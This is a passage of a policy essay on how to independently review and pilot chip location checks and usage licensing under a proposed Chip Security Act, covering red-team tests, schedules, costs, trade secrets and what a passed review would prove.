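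Because the hardware is expensive, the organisers of an open test of a location check could put a few dozen chips in a rented data centre and give registered participants remote control of them. They could also set up separate landmark servers for the participants to deceive. Participants would need written permission to attack and to publish, without the condition that SDMI attached to its prize money. The organisers should also publish the server's code and acceptance rules some weeks before the test, because reading the code exposed the flaws in the Swiss system.

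### The report and the decision

The report would say who took part, how long they worked, which tools they used and what each successful attack would cost per chip. It would also list anything the maker refused to show, as Aktas and colleagues did. The chipmaker could attach a reply but could not edit the text, and any reviewer who disagreed with the majority could publish a dissent with it. The contract would set the publication date, because Clipper's reviewers promised a final report that seems never to have appeared. If the review found a flaw, the reviewers could withhold the attack method for the usual repair period but would still publish their verdict on time.

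The Secretary would then compare the results with the published criteria and accept the mechanism, send it back for repair and another test, or reject it and rely on inspections. The Secretary might sometimes be right to override the criteria, for instance if smuggling suddenly grew, but should have to explain the decision in public. Few other checks would apply, because Huizenga's text adopts a section of existing export law that exempts such decisions from most of the ordinary procedures for challenging federal rules in court.

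### A pilot, and a way to stop

A pilot would apply the check to several thousand chips in a few data centres while inspectors continued their visits. It would show how often honest chips fail, which no laboratory can predict for every network. It could also measure missed diversions. With the owner's consent, outside monitors could secretly move chips out of a landmark's range, leave equipment behind to answer for them, and see whether anyone noticed. If the true miss rate were 5 per cent, the chance of catching 60 moves in a row would be

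0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046.

If the check caught the monitors' tricks in all 60 trials, that would be fairly good evidence that it misses fewer than one in 20, though only for the tricks they tried.

Nvidia will learn the answers to some of these questions from its roll-out to foreign cloud companies, but it decides what to publish. Martin reports that the company is also creating a team to test the national-security risk of its products, services and customers. That team could find a great deal, but it won't be independent because it will work for Nvidia.

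Commerce could offer companies in the pilot quicker licensing decisions without relaxing its other checks, which might attract enough volunteers. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that properly screened customers now face another layer of compliance. He would readily adopt Nvidia's tool if it helped to get sales approved.

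Testing has to continue after the pilot because products change. TDX gained its 34,862 new lines after one careful review, and a rule could require a fresh expert review after any large change. A permanent bug bounty can cover the periods between reviews, but someone must sort the reports. Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025) lists 103 submissions in the three months to that date. Swiss Post accepted five, rejected 84 and was still reviewing 14. It paid €4,500 in rewards.

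Suspension should work differently for the two kinds of failure. If a flaw endangers customers, Commerce should let them switch the check off immediately and send inspectors instead. If a flaw only helps smugglers, the check can keep running because it may still catch those who don't know about the flaw, but officials should stop treating a pass as evidence when they approve exports. The bill's waiver suits neither case. Commerce could instead write the final rule so that pings qualify only while the latest review remains valid.

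### The steps on the Act's calendar

Suppose the president signs the Chip Security Act on 31 December 2026 and Commerce wants to require a software location check by its one-year deadline.

| Period | Review of the software check | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| January–February 2027 | Threat model and criteria; a prototype already exists | First assessment begins |
| March–July 2027 | Expert review and red team, side by side | Report to Congress by 29 July |
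| August 2027 | Four-week open test | |
| September 2027 | Public report | Proposed rule by 27 September |
| October–December 2027 | Repairs, retesting and decision | Final rule and requirement by 31 December |
| 2028 | Pilot and continued testing | Second assessment by the end of the year |

Seven of the nine steps fit in the schedule, with no time to spare. The five months for expert review match the length of Google's 2025 work on TDX, but that team could build on an earlier review. A nine-month review like the one in 2023 would run until the end of November, two months after the proposed rule. DARPA's format would also take too long, because the attacks and the checking of their results took about six months in total. Government contracts can take months to sign, so a March start is realistic only if Commerce begins preparing before the Act passes.

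Only the pilot does not fit the schedule. Commerce could solve this by requiring inspections everywhere at the end of 2027 but pings only in the pilot's region, then requiring pings everywhere in the second half of 2028. This would delay the wider ping requirement but not inspections, which would stay in force even if the tests went badly.

Usage licensing in hardware would follow a very different timeline. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, so a prototype might exist between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. Even if development took only 18 months, a nine-month expert review would last until about March 2029. If the reviewers found a flaw in the circuits, the maker would have to design and manufacture new chips before anyone could test the fix.

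The Act does not direct the Secretary to require a control that could stop a chip. If the Secretary found authority to require one, the period for requiring improved mechanisms would end two years after the second assessment, at the end of 2030 on this calendar. On the slower estimate, the prototype would arrive just as that period closed, leaving no time for review. But the Act repeats the assessment annually for three years, which on one reading would set later deadlines.

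Licensing also needs more review than a location check does. Experts would have to examine the design before manufacture, while changes were still cheap, and a red team would have to attack the finished chips. Someone would then have to compare a scan of a chip with its design files to confirm that the factory had built what the experts approved. Baker and colleagues list that comparison among the problems that still need research. A licensing pilot would also be harder to reverse, because the maker would have to replace every chip in the trial if the circuit proved faulty.

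### What it would cost, and who would see the secrets

Cost is a weak objection to reviewing a software check. A rough budget, with assumed prices, might be:

- $2.6 million for red-team work, at DARPA's 13,000 hours and $200 an hour;
- $0.75 million for five experts working for five months, at $30,000 a month each;
- $1.5 million for 50 chips at $30,000 each;
- $2 million for rewards in the open test.

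The total is $6.85 million, or about 1.5 per cent of the $450 million the Trump administration requested for the Bureau of Industry and Security for 2027. Reviewing a licensing circuit would cost more, because the work needs specialised laboratories and would have to be redone for each new chip design. Chipmakers could pay through a levy, as long as NIST collected the money and chose how to spend it.

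Prizes are unlikely to exceed what a smuggling ring would pay, but they can compensate honest researchers for work they would otherwise do for free or not at all.

Trade secrets deserve more weight, because a chip's layout is very valuable to Nvidia's competitors as well as to smugglers. Past reviewers found workable compromises. The engineers who tested Copycode kept CBS's circuit diagrams confidential but published everything they discovered for themselves. Intel showed Google unreleased source code, and the resulting report revealed little to competitors beyond what Intel had chosen to release. Reviewers of an AI chip could likewise sign agreements that covered the layout and the source code but left them free to publish the verdict, the scope and the cost of each attack. A neutral arbiter could settle disputes over which details to remove.

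Secrecy can still leave part of a mechanism unreviewed, as it did with MCHECK. The Act lets the Secretary demand information for a record of exported chips, including "essential information relating to the chip security mechanisms", but probably not a complete design. Commerce can apply pressure more simply by refusing to count a mechanism as secure until its maker lets the reviewers see the parts it depends on. A maker that refused access could rely on audits instead.

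### What passing would prove

Passing the review would show only that particular people, with a known budget and known tools, had failed to beat the mechanism cheaply by a certain date.

Using two red teams makes it possible to estimate how many flaws remain, by a method that biologists use to count fish. If team A finds 10 flaws, team B finds 8, and 4 of these are the same, then

estimated total = 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20.

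The teams have found 14 flaws between them, so about six probably remain. If each team had found the same number as it did but they had none in common, many more would probably remain. The method is valid only if the teams work separately on the same version, so it can't be applied to the reviews of TDX. It also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice both teams will tend to find the easy ones and miss the hard ones, so the true number is likely to be higher than the estimate.

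A failed review is easier to interpret than a passed one. One working attack, repeated by another laboratory, proves that the mechanism can be beaten and gives an upper limit on the cost of beating it. Officials could use that figure to decide where the mechanism is still worth relying on.
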